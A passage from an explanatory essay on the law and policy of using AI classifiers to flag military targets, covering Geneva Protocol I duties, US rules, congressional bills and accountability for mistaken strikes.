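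The department's guidelines on responsible AI cover more than weapons, but they come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. The January 2026 strategy, which aims for an "AI-first" force, puts more weight on speed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of the ten officials reported requirements that didn't align with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, a classifier could get worse and nobody would notice. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, so it can't show how common these problems are,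 and some of the ten were at an early stage.

### The law that applies to any attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duties that matter most on the bridge road.

| Article | Duty | On the bridge road |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones | Direct attacks at army trucks, not farm lorries |
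| 50 | In case of doubt, consider a person a civilian | An unidentified driver counts as a civilian |
| 52 | Attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | A farm lorry that may or may not be carrying shells counts as civilian |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian | Look under the canvas if possible, and hold fire if there is hay |

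The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires it to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions. But the Pentagon used to deny, in its *Law of War Manual*, that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since revising the manual in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This comes close to articles 50 and 52 of the protocol, though it doesn't settle how strong the information has to be.

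Most, but not all, NATO members have ratified the protocol. Officers from two member countries could therefore be looking at the same Maven map under different treaty obligations, although their duty to verify a target would be much the same.

### May a commander rely on a label that is right 27 per cent of the time?

A commander may use the label to decide where to send a drone, but not as the only reason for a strike. In the hypothetical road example, striking every flagged vehicle would mean attacking nearly three civilian vehicles for each military one. Anyone who knew this would have to doubt each label, and when there is doubt, the law requires treating the people in the vehicle as civilians.

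"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Suppose the canvas-covered truck is an hour from the nearest friendly troops. An analyst can rewind the video in two minutes, and the drone can probably get a side view in ten. Another officer can ask whether any radio intercept places an army unit on the road. These checks are all feasible, so the commander must have them done before attacking.

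If troops under fire need the drone elsewhere, the side view may no longer be feasible, but that doesn't make the truck a lawful target. The commander still has only a label that is usually wrong, and has to let the truck pass unless other information shows that it is military.

The question is harder when the evidence is better, because the law sets no minimum percentage. Of the vehicles that passed the independent second check in the earlier example, 87 per cent were military. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the target was a combatant. A commander could more easily defend acting on 87 per cent if the truck were about to supply guns that were shelling a town than if it were parked. Even at 95 per cent, the duty to do everything feasible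 to verify the target would require another look if one were quick and safe.

The commander may not know the figure of 27 per cent, since the map may show only a red symbol and the supplier may have advertised 95 per cent accuracy. Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. But not knowing the figure would be a weak excuse after a few days on the invented road, because checking five random flags would almost certainly have revealed a false alarm.

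A strike on the bridge needs the same care. A bridge normally serves civilians, and it becomes a military objective if, for example, the enemy is using it to move supplies. If the only evidence of such use is a count of eleven "military" trucks, the commander has to verify the count, even though nobody plans to attack the trucks.

The duty to take feasible precautions can also favour using a classifier. If a tool reliably detected children near a target and was ready to use, a commander who left it switched off might have failed to do everything feasible.

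### International commitments on automation bias

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The declaration is not binding, but its wording is broad enough to include the road classifier. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that people who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" should have enough training to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

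UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have addressed the same problem. Their provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Because the talks concern weapons, a treaty based on that text could cover an operator supervising an autonomous drone but not an analyst who confirms the boxes a classifier draws on a screen. Neither document sets a test for whether training has worked.

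### Proposals in Congress

According to Military Times, witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Several bills would create legal duties if passed.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. A near miss on the bridge road might be a mislabelled farm lorry that an analyst recognised as harmless just before a strike. No assessment of civilian harm would record it. The bill would also give testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

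Much of the draft comes from a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. According to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons's office, the bill would sort both weapons and AI capabilities into two levels of risk and scale human oversight to match. The Pentagon could then regulate a classifier without calling it a weapon.

A House bill would go further on verification by requiring commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) applies to AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons. Its effect in the bridge road case would depend on what counts as an "AI-generated target". If the classifier labels a truck "military" and an officer then nominates it for a strike, the Pentagon could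 argue that the officer generated the target.

As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Should weapons rules extend to decision support?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the rules should cover such tools. In their view, these systems shape a decision before a person takes part in it, so leaving the final order to a person preserves less human judgement than current policy assumes. They propose extending Directive 3000.09 to require a named, accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. The systems would keep readable logs, and lawyers would review the systems as a "means or method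 of warfare", as they do weapons.

Commanders' existing legal duty to verify every target may not be enough, because it applies when someone plans an attack, and by then it may be too late to discover that nobody tested the classifier on local lorries. A review before fielding could require that test and make the supplier display the result. The review couldn't certify the labels permanently, because the same classifier might be right 27 per cent of the time on a normal day and 11 per cent when civilians flee.

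A stronger objection is that the category is too broad. Rosen and Anderson-Samways define decision-support systems as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers. This could include software that recommends when to order spare parts, and a weapons review of that software would waste lawyers' time. Their requirement for a named person is narrower, but it might miss the road classifier, which generates a label but no recommendation. A better rule would be based on use, and could apply whenever a machine's label may help put something on a target list, whatever the supplier calls the product.

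Delay can also get people killed, for example if a convoy drives into an ambush that an unapproved classifier would have detected. In his September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo also spares equipment that isn't a weapon, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. This is reasonable when a drone is seconds away, and the House bill similarly exempts missile defence. The case for skipping checks is weaker for a truck that will be on the road for another hour.

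The time needed to check targets depends on how careful the check is. Suppose each target passes through four stages before a strike and gets ten minutes of review at each. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours, or 83 people working an eight-hour shift. That is a lot of work, but a large air force could probably manage it. Approving new software also takes time. The Pentagon could reduce that delay by letting units use a classifier to choose where to look while testers decide whether its labels may be used to support a strike.

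### Who answers for an honest mistake?

A commander who honestly and reasonably mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army truck has generally not committed a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A commander who knew that most of the tool's labels were wrong and still attacked on the basis of a label alone could be reckless, and the label would be no defence.

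Armed forces can also discipline people for negligence that isn't a war crime. This might include an analyst who confirmed the label without opening the video, or an officer who lowered the threshold to find more targets without warning the people who used the map. Kahn and colleagues think the tool's use in the case of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted, and that early reports of Israeli officers having only seconds to judge its targets were probably wrong. If so, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set those levels. Discipline can be hard to apply when many people contributed to a mistake, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul.

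Naming one accountable person, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would give investigators somewhere to start. But it would be unfair to that person if they had neither access to the classifier's error rate nor the authority to delay the strike.

A state is responsible for what its forces do, even when no individual is guilty. If the strike was unlawful, the state owes reparation under international law. Governments often pay without admitting fault. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed on those terms to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

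The supplier is harder to hold responsible. In Small Wars Journal (2026), the military ethicist Jovana Davidovic says developers have a responsibility for the actions of any AI system they create, but US courts have been reluctant to make them pay damages. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 (*Koohi v. United States*), holding that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom US forces direct force in authorised military action. The family of a farmer killed because of a wrong label would probably face the same obstacle if they sued the classifier's maker in the United States.
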